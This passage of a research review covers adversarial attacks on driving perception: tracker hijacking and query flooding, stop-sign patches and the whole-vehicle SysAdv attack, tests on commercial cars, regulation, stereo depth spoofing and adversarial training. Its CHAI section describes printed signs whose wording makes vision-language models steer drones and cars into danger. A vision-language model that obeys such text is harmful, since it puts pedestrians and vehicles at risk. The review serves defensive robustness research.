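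People following simple instructions succeeded less often. Their best success rate was 45%, against a tracker that confused identities in 14% to 20% of ordinary crossings. Against StrongSORT, which uses a more adaptive Kalman filter and compares appearance, every attempt failed except in one setting with similar clothes, where 15% succeeded. The outdoor tests also counted a one-way transfer as a success, while the simulations required a full and lasting swap.

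### Scoring identities as well as boxes

Identity swaps hardly affect some tracking scores. Multiple Object Tracking Accuracy (MOTA) is calculated by adding up the missed objects, false boxes and identity switches in all frames, dividing the total by the number of real objects, counted once per frame, and subtracting the result from 1. If two people are visible for 100 frames and the tracker swaps their identities halfway through, there are 2 errors among 200 counted objects, and MOTA is still 99%.

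*HOTA* (2020) introduced Higher Order Tracking Accuracy to give detection and identity equal weight. At one IoU threshold $\alpha$, the review *In Pursuit of Many* (2022) writes it as:

$$\text{HOTA}_\alpha = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_{c} A(c)}{TP+FN+FP}}, \qquad A(c) = \frac{TPA}{TPA+FNA+FPA}$$

$TP$, $FN$ and $FP$ are the numbers of correct detections, missed objects and false boxes. For each correct detection $c$, $TPA$ counts the frames in which the tracker gives the same real object the same identity number. $FNA$ counts the object's other frames, and $FPA$ counts other uses of that number. The final score is the average over 19 thresholds from 0.05 to 0.95.

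For each detection in the example, the link is right in 50 frames, the person has the other number in 50, and the number belongs to the other person in 50. $A(c)$ is therefore 50/150, or one third, and HOTA is its square root, 58%.

### Trackers that pass queries between frames

Some newer trackers use a transformer instead of a separate matching program. For each object, the transformer keeps a track query, a list of numbers that encodes the object's appearance and movement, and passes it to the next frame. *Out of Sight, Out of Track*, from April 2026, describes two attacks on this design.

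Query flooding exploits the limit on how many queries a tracker can keep. It creates confident false tracks that resemble earlier real ones, so the tracker drops real objects to make room. Memory corruption instead makes an object's current query as different as possible from its previous one, which breaks the link between frames.

Both attacks use 50 PGD steps of size 1 with a budget of 8, and each perturbation covers one frame. These are the HOTA scores on MOT17. Daedalus is an older attack that floods a detector with false boxes:

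| Tracker | Clean | Daedalus | Tracker hijacking | Query flooding | Memory corruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOTR | 58.6 | 45.9 | 46.1 | 45.9 | 45.9 |
| MOTRv2 | 60.0 | 39.2 | 56.3 | 39.3 | 46.8 |
| MeMOTR | 67.4 | 42.4 | 55.9 | 41.4 | 41.6 |
| Samba | 62.9 | 54.4 | 57.4 | 45.5 | 48.0 |
| CO-MOT | 58.2 | 40.0 | 51.7 | 37.3 | 41.7 |

The paper argues that older attacks work poorly on these trackers because those attacks target parts the new design lacks. That is mostly true of hijacking, which relies on a Kalman filter. But Daedalus did about as much damage as query flooding to the first three trackers, and only Samba was much more vulnerable to the new attacks. Memory corruption had a clearer advantage against MeMOTR on MOT20, where it lowered the score from 69.6 to 37.7, while Daedalus lowered it to 62.5.

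Simple image filters helped some trackers. Slightly changing the colours, adding noise or blurring the image brought MOTRv2 back to about 53 and MeMOTR to about 63 after query flooding, while MOTR stayed near 47. Memory corruption was harder to undo, and Samba recovered only to about 51. The attacks did not account for the filters, so an adaptive attack would probably do more damage.

The paper also simulates attacks on the camera itself, using sound to shake its stabiliser or electromagnetic interference to add coloured stripes. Over three frames, the memory-corruption versions lowered HOTA on MOT17 by 6 to 16 points. The researchers calibrated the simulations on real cameras but did not test the attacks on a working system.

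### Attacking every frame

Tracking gives little protection when an attacker controls the whole video. In *Adversarial Tracking* (November 2026), Wu, Chan and colleagues altered 300 consecutive frames on each of seven simulated driving maps, with a perturbation budget of 8. Their attack raises the confidence of all candidate boxes and shrinks them, which floods the tracker with false detections. It takes only one gradient step per frame but carries the perturbation forward from each frame to the next, as RTAA does for single-object trackers.

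Under attack, the HOTA scores of four trackers fell from 53–56 to 15–17 with YOLOv3 as the detector. With YOLOv4, they fell to 25–27. The choice of detector therefore affected scores under attack more than the choice of tracker did. The lowest MOTA was −773%, or almost nine errors for every real object.

Wu and colleagues conclude that attacking the detector alone is enough to defeat tracking. This is compatible with the 2019 result because that result concerned attacks that hide an object too briefly, while false boxes that persist for hundreds of frames easily pass a six-frame test.

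A single perturbation for all frames was generally weaker. Most of the false boxes it created were labeled "bird" with YOLOv3 and "chair" with YOLOv4, so a driving system that tracks only vehicles would discard many of them.

### Would a robust detector be enough?

No one appears to have adversarially trained a complete multi-object tracker. *SkeleVision* (2022) noted that few defences existed for any kind of tracking, and its method follows only one person. Lin and colleagues left defences to future work, and *Out of Sight, Out of Track* tested only image filters as defences.

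Tracking by detection is hard to train this way because the matching step is discrete and has no useful gradient. Query-based trackers are a better candidate, since gradients can pass through the whole model. Training would be slow, though, because the 50-step attack takes about 3 seconds per frame on one graphics card. Attacking 10,000 training frames once would take more than eight hours. Fewer steps or free adversarial training would reduce this time.

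For tracking by detection, the obvious substitute is to adversarially train only the detector. This should make it harder to hide objects, flood the tracker or create the precise box required for hijacking, but none of these studies tested such a detector inside a tracker.

Partial robustness may not be enough against hijacking. Suppose an attack has a 10% chance of creating the required box in each frame, independently of other frames, and must do so in three consecutive frames. In ten seconds of video, it has about a 24% chance of succeeding at least once. If the per-frame chance is 20%, this rises to 86%. A hiding attack with either per-frame success rate would almost never cause 60 misses in a row.

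A robust detector would not help against the walking attack, because every detection in that attack is correct. Wang and colleagues suggest adding depth measurements, comparing appearance more reliably and using better motion models. They warn that tuning a tracker for sudden stops and starts could cause more identity switches when nobody is attacking it.

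## Road signs and whole vehicles under attack

Researchers usually report how often an attack fools a detector in single frames. A car can miss a stop sign in many frames and still stop, because the detector's output passes through a tracker and planning software before it reaches the brakes. Researchers at the University of California, Irvine, have twice tested published attacks on complete systems, first on a simulated car and then on cars sold to the public.

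### Stop signs and a simulated car

In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) tested RP2, SIB and FTE, three published attacks that use printed patterns to hide stop signs from a detector. They tested five attack-detector pairs, using YOLOv2, YOLOv3, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN as the detectors.

They printed full-size signs, placed them beside a real road and filmed them from 45 metres down to 4. They measured how often the detector found the sign in each of nine distance ranges. A simulated car then drove towards a stop sign, and the simulator deleted detections to match the rate measured for each range. The car had a tracker with a Kalman filter, a planner from Baidu Apollo and speed control from OpenPilot, a driver-assistance system.

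The car made ten runs at each of 25, 30 and 35 miles per hour, the usual speeds on roads with stop signs. None of the attacks made it cross the stop line. Yet when tested on the detector alone, four of the five pairs of attack and detector had average success rates between 41% and 71%. The fifth, SIB against Faster R-CNN, had 5%.

The averages were misleading because they gave equal weight to every distance. These are the detection rates for YOLOv2, the detector with the highest attack success rate:

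| Distance | Ordinary sign | Sign with RP2 pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 4–5 m | 100% | 58.2% |
| 5–10 m | 100% | 90.0% |
| 10–15 m | 71.3% | 76.2% |
| 15–20 m | 31.3% | 34.6% |
| 20–45 m (five ranges) | 0% | 0–0.1% |

RP2's success rate of 71.2% is the share of signs missed, averaged over the nine ranges. YOLOv2 can't find an ordinary sign beyond 20 metres either, and its average miss rate for ordinary signs is 66.4%, so the pattern added less than 5 percentage points. Between 10 and 20 metres, YOLOv2 found the patterned sign slightly more often than the ordinary one.

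Newer detectors find signs from farther away, so attacks on them had more effect at long range. The attacks still failed before the car had to brake. A car travelling at 30 mph needed about 15 metres to stop, and YOLOv3 found the sign with the SIB pattern in 90.4% of frames between 15 and 20 metres, so the tracker already had a stable track of it.

### How much depends on the brakes

The result also depended on how hard the car could brake. A car that slows at a constant rate $a$ from speed $v$ needs a distance of

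$$d_{\text{brake}} = \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

At 35 mph (15.6 m/s), the braking distance is about 20 metres with a deceleration of 6.0 m/s² and 36 metres with 3.4 m/s². Wang and colleagues treat 6.0 m/s² as the vehicle's maximum deceleration and 3.4 m/s² as a safe rate for ordinary braking. The braking distances in the main test match the higher rate.

A further test at 35 mph covered both gentle and hard braking, with several tracker settings. With gentle braking, the original FTE attack on YOLOv5 made the car cross the line in 20% of runs with Apollo's settings and 50% with the settings of Autoware, another open-source driving system. With hard braking, the car never crossed the line. A car that brakes gently has to detect the sign from farther away, where the attack works better.

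The simulation may also have underestimated the effect of the attacks because it deleted detections independently of one another. On a real road, misses tend to come in long runs, which can make a tracker drop a sign.

### SysAdv: an attack designed for the whole vehicle

Wang and colleagues then designed SysAdv, which adapts existing attacks to the way a car approaches a sign by making two changes to how the attacker optimises the pattern.

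The first concerns the size of the sign in the image. Earlier attacks practised on all sizes equally often, but a moving car records many more frames in which the sign is small. If a sign of width $L$ is at distance $D$ from a camera with focal length $f$, its width in the image is $s = fL/D$. At constant speed, the number of frames $F$ at each size follows

$$\frac{dF}{ds} \propto \frac{1}{s^2}$$

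The car therefore records about four times as many frames in which the sign is 30 pixels wide as frames in which it is 60 pixels wide. SysAdv uses this distribution of sizes.

The second change concentrates the attack on the distances at which detecting the sign can affect whether the car stops in time. Once the car is closer than its braking distance, detecting the sign can no longer prevent a violation. At very long distances, the detector wouldn't find the sign even without the attack.

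The table shows the percentage of ten runs in which the car crossed the stop line. It includes only speeds at which the car always stopped for an ordinary sign.

| Detector and speed | Original attack | Realistic sizes only | Critical distances only | SysAdv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2, 25 mph | 0 | 90 | 100 | 100 |
| YOLOv3, 25 mph | 0 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| YOLOv3, 30 mph | 0 | 0 | 30 | 100 |
| YOLOv5, 25 mph | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
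| YOLOv5, 30 mph | 0 | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| YOLOv5, 35 mph | 0 | 30 | 40 | 100 |

SysAdv raised the average from 0% to about 72%. (The 10% for YOLOv5 at 25 mph required an extra term that favours smooth patterns.) The success rate against the detector alone rose much less, from 41.0% to 62.3% for YOLOv5. The distance at which the attack succeeded mattered more than this overall rate. At 35 mph, the improved attack hid the sign from YOLOv5 in at least 93% of frames beyond 20 metres, which was about the braking distance.

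The car was safer at lower speeds. At 25 mph it could stop in about 10 metres, and the attack without the extra term hid the sign in only 4% of frames between 10 and 15 metres.

The published attacks were more dangerous when they targeted pedestrians. Wang and colleagues digitally added the pattern of an existing adversarial T-shirt to people in real videos and used the resulting detection rates in the simulator. The original pattern led to collisions in 47% of runs, averaged over three detectors and three speeds, and SysAdv raised this to 82%. Wang and colleagues report no collision rate without the pattern, so the attack may not have caused every crash. Still, given these results, the 0% for stop signs is weak evidence that tracking and planning make a vehicle safe from attacks on its detector.

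SysAdv assumes the attacker has full access to the detector, and Wang and colleagues did not test it on a real vehicle. Later work on defences used it as a test attack. AdROD, for example, made SysAdv patches on stop signs succeed in a much smaller share of frames, but this does not show how many violations would remain.

### Tests on commercial cars

Many new cars read traffic signs with a camera behind the windscreen and show them on the dashboard. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four such cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*. They label them C1 to C4 and reveal only that the cars are four of these five models: Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson.

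The researchers had no access to the cars' software, so they computed the three attacks on YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN and tested whether the patterns also worked on the cars. C1 recognised only stop signs, C3 and C4 only speed limit signs, and C2 both, which gave five pairs of car and sign. With three attacks and two detectors, this made 30 combinations.

They tested each combination three times on the roof of a car park, in sunny weather and at 5 mph. An attack succeeded if the car did not display the speed limit as it passed the sign or, for a stop sign, did not display the sign before passing it.

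| Car and sign | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| C1, stop sign | 0 of 6 |
| C2, stop sign | 2 of 6 |
| C2, 25 mph limit | 0 of 6 |
| C3, 25 mph limit | 0 of 6 |
| C4, 25 mph limit | 0 of 6 |

One version each of RP2 and SIB hid the stop sign from C2 in all three runs. The other 28 combinations never succeeded, so the overall success rate was 6.7%. In their developers' own tests, the attacks had averaged 51.6% on detectors they weren't designed for. FTE failed on all four cars, although its developers had reported success against an unnamed commercial car.

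Success against one car was a poor predictor of success against the others, or even of success with other signs on the same car. But a vulnerability in one popular model can affect every car that runs the same software. Wang and colleagues told the manufacturers of all four cars about their results before publication.

They estimate that the tests represent at least 33.2% of the sign-reading systems sold in the United States in 2023. This estimate is too high because it includes all sales of the five possible brands, although they tested four cars and only one model from each brand.

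The low speed probably made it harder for the attacks to succeed. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at 5 mph, but only about 3 seconds at 35 mph, so the cameras had far more time to detect each sign than they would have on a road.

### Spatial memorization

Three of the four cars stored the position of a detected sign and kept it in memory until they had passed the sign, a design that Wang and colleagues call spatial memorization. A tracker normally drops an object within about 3 seconds of losing it.

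To test this, the researchers parked each car in front of a sign, showed the sign for 1 or 3 seconds and then hid it. After 20, 40 or 60 seconds, they drove past the place where it had been. C2, C3 and C4 kept the sign in memory in every run, while C1 always lost it.

The researchers suggest that this memory is a major reason why the attacks failed, since one short detection is enough to put the sign on the dashboard. But it can't be the only reason, because all six attacks on C1 failed even though C1 had no such memory. Two attacks succeeded on C2, which did have this memory, so they must have kept the sign hidden for nearly the whole approach. Another possible reason for the failures is that an attack that fools YOLOv5 may not fool the different network inside a car.

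### Hiding a sign and faking one

Spatial memorization makes a sign harder to hide, because the attack has to succeed every time the system could detect the sign. It also makes a false sign easier to create, because that attack only has to succeed once.

Wang and colleagues measure this with two scores, SysHA for hiding attacks and SysAA for attacks that make a sign appear:

$$\text{SysHA} = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \left(f_i\right)^{\frac{d}{nvt}}, \qquad \text{SysAA} = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} \left(1-f_i\right)^{\frac{d}{nvt}}$$

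Here $d$ is the distance from which the system can normally detect a sign, divided into $n$ equal stretches. The attack works in a fraction $f_i$ of the frames in stretch $i$. The car travels at speed $v$ and needs at least time $t$ to detect and memorise a sign, so it has $d/(vt)$ chances to memorise the sign.

Suppose a car can detect a sign from 40 metres, travels at 10 metres per second and needs 1 second to memorise a sign, so it has four chances to do so before passing. A hiding attack must succeed at all four. If it succeeds 80% of the time at each chance, the sign stays hidden with a probability of 0.8⁴, or 41%. An attack that creates a false sign needs to succeed only once, so with the same success rate, the probability that the car memorises the false sign is 1 − 0.2⁴, or 99.8%.

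| Success rate at each of four chances | Real sign stays hidden | Car memorises a false sign |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6% | 94% |
| 60% | 13% | 97% |
| 80% | 41% | 99.8% |
| 95% | 81% | almost 100% |

Averaging over all frames conceals the difference between hiding a sign and creating a false one. An attack that always works in the first half of the approach and never in the second has an average success rate of 50%, even though it would always fail to hide a real sign and always succeed in creating a false one.

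The table also shows what a partly robust detector could achieve. If adversarial training lowered an attack's success at each chance from 80% to 60%, a real sign would stay hidden 13% of the time instead of 41%. A false sign would still succeed 97% of the time, down from 99.8%.

When Wang and colleagues rescored the printed attacks with this measure, most hiding attacks looked much weaker. Against the detectors they were designed for, RP2's score fell from 56.8% to 6.6% and FTE's from 47.5% to 5.2%. SIB's fell from 87.1% to 45.1%, which is still high enough to matter. Against six other detectors, the three attacks' average score fell from 39.1% to 12.6%.

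Another published version of SIB creates false stop signs. It scored 87.6% against its own target and averaged 64.2% against the six other detectors. The hiding version had looked stronger on the older per-frame measure. Better designs may not be necessary for false signs, since one refinement raised RP2's average success per frame from under 70% to over 80% but its score with memory only from 98.2% to 100%.

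The two scores are rough estimates. The cars could memorise a sign within 1 second, but nobody outside the manufacturers knows the shortest time they need. If a single 0.05-second frame were enough, the car in the example would have 80 chances to memorise the sign instead of four, and an attack that works 99% of the time on each chance would keep the sign hidden in only 45% of approaches. Wang and colleagues therefore average over values of $t$ from 0.05 to 1 second. The formula also assumes a 50% chance of hiding the sign during a second in which the detector finds it in half the frames, although ten detections in twenty frames might well be enough for the car to memorise it.

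SysHA is better suited to systems that display signs on a dashboard than to cars that brake by themselves. In the 35 mph simulation, SysAdv made the car run the stop sign every time, even though YOLOv5 detected the sign in every frame between 5 and 10 metres. SysHA would score this attack zero because it failed completely in that range, but by then the car was too close to stop. To defeat automatic braking, an attack only has to hide the sign until the car is within its braking distance.

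### How dangerous are these attacks?

The commercial tests are the best evidence that the danger is limited. Wang and colleagues conclude from these tests and the rescored attacks that existing hiding attacks are unlikely to affect commercial sign readers in general. In the cars they tested, an attack only removed a sign from the dashboard, and an attentive driver would still see the real sign.

Other sensors can also help. In their simulation study, Wang and colleagues suggest checking a camera's pedestrian detections against LiDAR, which measures distances with laser light. They don't consider this a complete defence, and cite earlier work on objects designed to evade both sensors. LiDAR is also less useful for signs, because it can detect a sign more easily than it can read the speed limit on it. On public roads, maps could provide some of that missing information. Maps weren't a factor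 in the commercial tests because the signs were temporary. For 12 of the 13 brands known to read signs with a camera, the researchers found no evidence that the car combined the camera with another source.

Cruder attacks, such as removing or covering a stop sign, require no knowledge of neural networks and affect every car, as well as human drivers. An attacker might prefer a patterned sign because people can still read it and may not report it. That advantage matters most if many cars drive without an attentive person at the wheel.

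The attacks deserve to be taken seriously partly because an attacker needs only a printed sheet of paper and a detector that anyone can download. With these, the researchers hid a stop sign from one popular car in every run. Attacks on complete systems have also worked in simulation. These include SysAdv and the track-hijacking patch from *ControlLoc*, which caused crashes.

The tests on commercial cars left out the attacks most likely to be dangerous. They covered only attacks that hide signs, although false signs should be much easier to create in cars with spatial memorization, and a false stop sign could cause sudden braking. They also excluded SysAdv, because nobody had shown that it works on detectors other than its target. As a result, no test on these cars used a pattern designed for the whole vehicle at a realistic driving speed.

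The 0% for stop signs in the simulation and the early scores of RobustDet both came from attacks poorly suited to their target, and both changed when researchers used better ones. RobustDet, for example, seemed robust until someone attacked it with smaller steps. The stop-sign attacks published before 2023 seem to pose little danger to most cars, but the tests are much less reassuring about an attacker who designs a pattern for a particular car.

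### The EU AI Act

European law already mentions adversarial examples, but the rule does not apply directly to most cars. Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure to an appropriate level. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) distinguishes unintended changes in a model's output caused by attacks from those with other causes, such as a shift in the data. Article 15 covers both, with errors and faults in its fourth paragraph and deliberate attacks in its fifth (European Commission, *Article 15*).

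The fifth paragraph calls for measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and otherwise address "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". The article sets no perturbation budget or minimum score, and leaves the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks. A manufacturer could therefore choose adversarial training, a patch filter or a second sensor.

According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*, the requirements take effect on 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and on 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs explains that AI in a vehicle can count as high-risk if it needs third-party approval, but that only some of the Act's provisions then apply to it directly. The amended text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2* lists the provisions that do, and Article 15 is not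 among them.

Article 15 can still affect cars indirectly. Under the European Commission's *Article 109*, the Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 15, into account when it writes certain new vehicle safety rules for AI safety components. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) points out that this provision covers the requirements for the systems themselves but not the separate obligations on the companies that provide them.

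A change to the Act in July 2026 may also exclude some sign-reading systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) narrows the term "safety component" to systems whose intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Its introduction excludes systems meant only for user assistance, convenience or automation. A system that brakes for a stop sign would probably still count, but one that only shows the speed limit on a dashboard might not, depending on the purpose its provider gives it.

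### UN Regulation 155 and ISO/PAS 8800

UN Regulation 155 is the main binding rule on vehicle cybersecurity. It has applied to all new vehicles in the EU since July 2024 and to new vehicle types in Great Britain since June 2026, according to *UN R155 compliance*, a guide by the car security company VicOne.

UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) requires a manufacturer to have a certified system for managing cyber risks and to assess the risks for each vehicle type. The manufacturer must test its security measures before approval, and the authority then tests a sample of them on a vehicle. The manufacturer must also report at least once a year on new attacks and on whether its protections still work.

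An annex lists the threats that every risk assessment must cover. Most concern hacked servers, messages, software updates and ports, and the list does not include adversarial examples or altered road signs. The closest entries are interference with sensors and manipulation of the information a sensor collects. The example for the second is a magnet placed near a gearbox sensor, and the listed remedy is to prevent and detect unauthorised access. That remedy would not help against a sticker on a public road sign, because placing one requires no access to the car.

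Manufacturers must also consider "any other relevant risk", which could include patterned signs. But the regulation defines cybersecurity as protection from cyber threats to electrical or electronic components, so a manufacturer might argue that a printed sign is not a cyber threat. The annex also suggests countering manipulated sensor data by comparing data from different sources, much like the proposed check with LiDAR.

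ISO/PAS 8800, a specification from the standards body ISO (2024), addresses the safety of AI in production road vehicles. It covers dangerous behaviour caused by inadequate AI outputs, systematic errors and random hardware faults. Its contents list includes chapters on testing, on how manufacturers argue that a system is safe, and on monitoring vehicles after sale. A detector's failure to recognise a stop sign could count as an inadequate output whatever the cause, but ISO's summary of the scope does not mention deliberate attacks. ISO already lists the specification for revision.

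## Attacks on driving systems that bypass the object detector

Patterned signs and clothing make a detector miss an object, misplace it or report one that isn't there. A vehicle can also go wrong even when its detector works correctly, because it relies on other parts of the system to read text, measure distances and choose a path. Some newer driving systems have no separate detector.

### Printed commands

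A vision-language model takes images and text as input and returns text. Researchers have begun to let such models make decisions for drones and cars, hoping that the models' general knowledge will help in situations missing from the training data. The model's answer, such as "brake" or "turn left", becomes a command to the vehicle. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) showed in *CHAI* that an attacker can change this command with a readable sign.

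The attacker can query the model and knows the operator's instructions to it, but has no access to its weights. The attack designs a sign in two stages:

1. A language model proposes short phrases. The attack pastes each phrase into several images in plain colours and counts how often the vehicle's model gives the answer the attacker wants. The language model uses these results to propose new phrases.
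2. A random search tries combinations of phrases and colours, keeps the most successful ones and draws its next samples mostly from similar combinations.

Like a printed patch, each sign has to work on many images. The wording matters more than the colours. In a drone-landing task, signs with poorly chosen words in optimised colours succeeded 6.3% of the time, those with good phrases in plain colours 25.5%, and those with good phrases in optimised colours 72.8%.

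Burbano and colleagues tested two models, GPT-4o and the smaller InternVL2.5, on three tasks. DriveLM, a driving system, answers questions about six camera images of a street and then chooses an action. In the landing task, a drone chooses between an empty roof and a crowded one. CloudTrack, a drone tracker, decides whether a car matches a description, and the attacker labels an ordinary car as a police car. On the images used to design the signs, the attack on GPT-4o succeeded 81.8% of the time for DriveLM and 72.8% for landing. On new images, the models gave the attacker's answer at these rates, in per cent:

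| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, CHAI sign | InternVL2.5, no sign | InternVL2.5, CHAI sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveLM | 2.1 | 81.9 | 33.1 | 51.3 |
| Drone landing | 0 | 71.4 | 21.9 | 52.2 |
| CloudTrack | 0 | 91.0 | 15.0 | 66.5 |

With InternVL2.5, DriveLM chose the attacker's action a third of the time even when no sign was present, so the attack added only 18 points. The image sets are also small, totaling little more than a hundred images.

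In a flight simulator where a drone's movements changed what its camera recorded next, a sign reading "Safe to land" diverted the drone to a debris-covered roof in 92% of runs. The researchers also photographed printed signs from a small robot car facing an obstacle. GPT-4o chose to drive forward in 88% of cases with the sign on the obstacle and 93% with the sign beside it, compared with 4% without a sign. The researchers did not test production cars.

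GPT-4o still recognised the danger. For the robot car, it mentioned a possible collision but recommended going ahead because the sign suggested this was safe. In a DriveLM scene, it identified the pedestrians on the crossing but chose to turn left anyway. Better object detection would not have prevented either mistake.

Ordinary adversarial patches were much less effective. On LLaVA, another vision-language model, a patch covering 5.5% of the image succeeded in 10% of landing tests, and one covering 64% succeeded in 40%. *Toward Inherently Robust VLMs Against Visual Perception Attacks* (2025) likewise reports that vision-language models resist unfamiliar attacks on vehicle perception better than ordinary networks, even without adversarial training. This resistance offers little protection against a sign that works because the model can read it.

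The success rates may not apply to newer models. *Reading Between the Pixels* (Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg, 2026) found that vulnerability to text in images varies widely between models. General-purpose models are also only beginning to drive real cars. In *DrivingBench* (Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler, 2026), four of them steered a Toyota Corolla around traffic cones in a car park at low speed. GPT-6 Astra finished the course on its second attempt, and no other attempt got past the halfway point.

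Adversarial training could in principle help against printed commands. A developer would search for the most misleading signs, as CHAI does, and train the model to choose the right action despite them. Burbano and colleagues leave this to future work. The hard part is defining the right action, because a sign may change what a driver should do, whereas a faint change to the pixels never does. A car should turn left when a road worker holds up a sign saying so, but ignore the same words on an attacker's poster.

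Attackers can also choose from a very large range of signs. Signs in Chinese and Spanish worked on DriveLM, as did the mixed phrase "Turn izquierda". Training on a fixed list of phrases might therefore fail against new ones, much as training on 50 ready-made patches failed against newly optimised ones.

Burbano and colleagues suggest filtering images for written commands, training models to ignore them, and adapting certified patch defences. They reject the simpler remedies of accepting only authenticated instructions, which is impractical on a public street, and ignoring all text, which would stop a vehicle from following legitimate signs.

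### False distances in stereo cameras

A detector can find the car ahead and draw a perfect box around it while another part of the system gets its distance wrong. Stereo cameras measure distance by photographing a scene from two positions side by side. A nearby object shifts more between the two images than a distant one. If $d$ is this shift in pixels, $f$ the focal length in pixels and $B$ the spacing between the cameras, the distance is:

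$$Z = \frac{fB}{d}$$

To find $d$, the system takes a small area of the left image and looks for the best match along the same row of the right image. This works poorly on a repeating pattern because several positions match almost equally well. *DepthVanish* (2025) writes the ambiguity as:

$$C(x,d) \approx C(x,\,d+ns), \qquad n = \ldots,-1,0,1,\ldots$$

Here $C$ is the cost of matching the pixel at position $x$ with a shift of $d$, and $s$ is the width of one repeat in pixels.

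Suppose the focal length is 1,000 pixels, the cameras are 12 cm apart, and a car 10 metres away carries vertical stripes that repeat every 4 cm. The correct shift is 12 pixels, and the pattern repeats every 4 pixels:

| Match | Shift | Estimated distance |
|---|---|---|
| One repeat too few | 8 pixels | 15 m |
| Correct | 12 pixels | 10 m |
| One repeat too many | 16 pixels | 7.5 m |
| Two repeats too many | 20 pixels | 6 m |

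For a flat pattern that faces the cameras and repeats every $P$ centimetres, the false distance is $Z \cdot B/(B+nP)$. An error of one repeat therefore puts these stripes at 1.5 or 0.75 times their true distance, however far away they are. An attacker can change the size of the distance error by changing the stripe width.

In *Illusion of Depth*, Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026) used simple repeating patterns to control the estimated distance of real obstacles. On the ZED2, a commercial stereo camera, they made obstacles appear up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer. If all possible matches between the left and right images were equally good, the attacker couldn't choose between them. The paper traces the vulnerability to how the cameras sample pixels and how they are calibrated. Small sampling differences probably make one of the wrong matches look slightly better than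 the correct one.

University of Florida researchers tested a second commercial camera, two standard matching algorithms, three neural networks and a system that combines stereo images with LiDAR. According to *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026), they all had the same weakness, and a small, well-placed pattern can be enough to trick them. In a *DepthVanish* test, by contrast, simply repeating a pattern within a patch had almost no effect, and the system estimated 7.1 metres for a true distance of 7 metres. The spacing of the pattern and how it falls on the pixels may explain the difference.

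The researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, which made part of it seem closer. Only half a second of this triggered emergency braking in a widely used autonomous driving framework. The attack also worked at up to 40 km/h in CARLA, a driving simulator. Sudden braking endangers the vehicles behind, and making an obstacle seem farther away could delay necessary braking.

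False matches can also arise without a printed pattern. *DoubleStar* (2021) shone light from two sources at stereo cameras, which matched the glare of one source with the glare of the other, creating false obstacles. Ordinary fences can cause similar errors without any attack.

Existing defences did not stop the repeating patterns. Bhupathiraju and colleagues propose using the similarity scores from the matching step to detect and suppress false distances. An ordinary surface usually has one clearly best match, whereas a striped one has several that score almost equally well. For the standard algorithms, their software recognises repeated patterns and prevents the system from selecting the wrong match. For neural networks, they modified the models. Discarding every ambiguous match would be unsafe, because the vehicle would then have no distance for a real obstacle.

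Adversarial training can't help the standard matching algorithms, which have no learned weights to update, but it could help neural networks, which might learn to use other clues, such as the edges of the pattern or the apparent size of the car. If a repeating pattern fills the whole view, though, the two images may fit several distances equally well, and training can't recover the missing information. The University of Florida researchers chose to correct the matching problem itself instead of adding training examples.

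### Adversarial training for end-to-end driving models

An end-to-end driving model turns camera images into a planned path or steering commands, and developers train all its parts together. Like a query-based tracker, it suits adversarial training because gradients can pass through the whole model. As with detectors, the difficulty is choosing which loss to attack.

Early results showed that adversarial training can make driving worse. *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning* (2022) trained networks to predict the curvature of the road from a camera image, with perturbation budgets from 0 to 8. It then tested them in closed-loop simulation, where each steering decision changes the next image. Adversarial training significantly harmed driving in conditions missing from the training data, especially in autumn scenes.

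Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Module-wise Adaptive Adversarial Training for End-to-end Autonomous Driving*, adapted the method to larger models. One of them, UniAD, has separate modules for tracking objects, mapping the road, predicting movement, predicting which areas will be occupied, and planning a path. Their method, MA²T, adds perturbations to the input of every module, not only to the camera images. All the perturbations raise the same weighted sum of losses:

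$$\max_{\delta_1,\ldots,\delta_5}\; \sum_{j=1}^{5} w_j L_j$$

$L_j$ is the loss of module $j$ and $w_j$ is its weight. Every 100 batches, MA²T gives more weight to modules whose losses are falling slowly. The reported weights for planning, tracking and mapping were 1.023, 1.009 and 0.981, so the adjustment changed them very little.

Zhang and colleagues also tried attacking each module's own loss, or only the planning loss, but training on the total loss reduced planning errors most. Zhang and Wang's approach for detectors does the opposite and avoids summing the losses.

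The table gives the average distance, in metres, between the planned path and the correct one over three seconds. VAD is a second end-to-end model.

| Model and training | Clean images | FGSM | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD, standard | 1.08 | 2.18 | 2.43 | 2.55 |
| UniAD, PGD training | 1.46 | 1.47 | 2.00 | 2.31 |
| UniAD, MA²T | 1.28 | 1.62 | 1.72 | 1.78 |
| VAD, standard | 0.73 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 1.35 |
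| VAD, PGD training | 1.26 | 1.33 | 1.31 | 1.42 |
| VAD, MA²T | 1.08 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 1.24 |

MA²T clearly helped UniAD under the stronger attacks. The evidence that it helped VAD is much weaker, because VAD's error on clean images rose by almost half with MA²T. The MA²T version of VAD also planned better under FGSM and PGD than on clean images. This means the two attacks failed, so the scores under them are little evidence of robustness.

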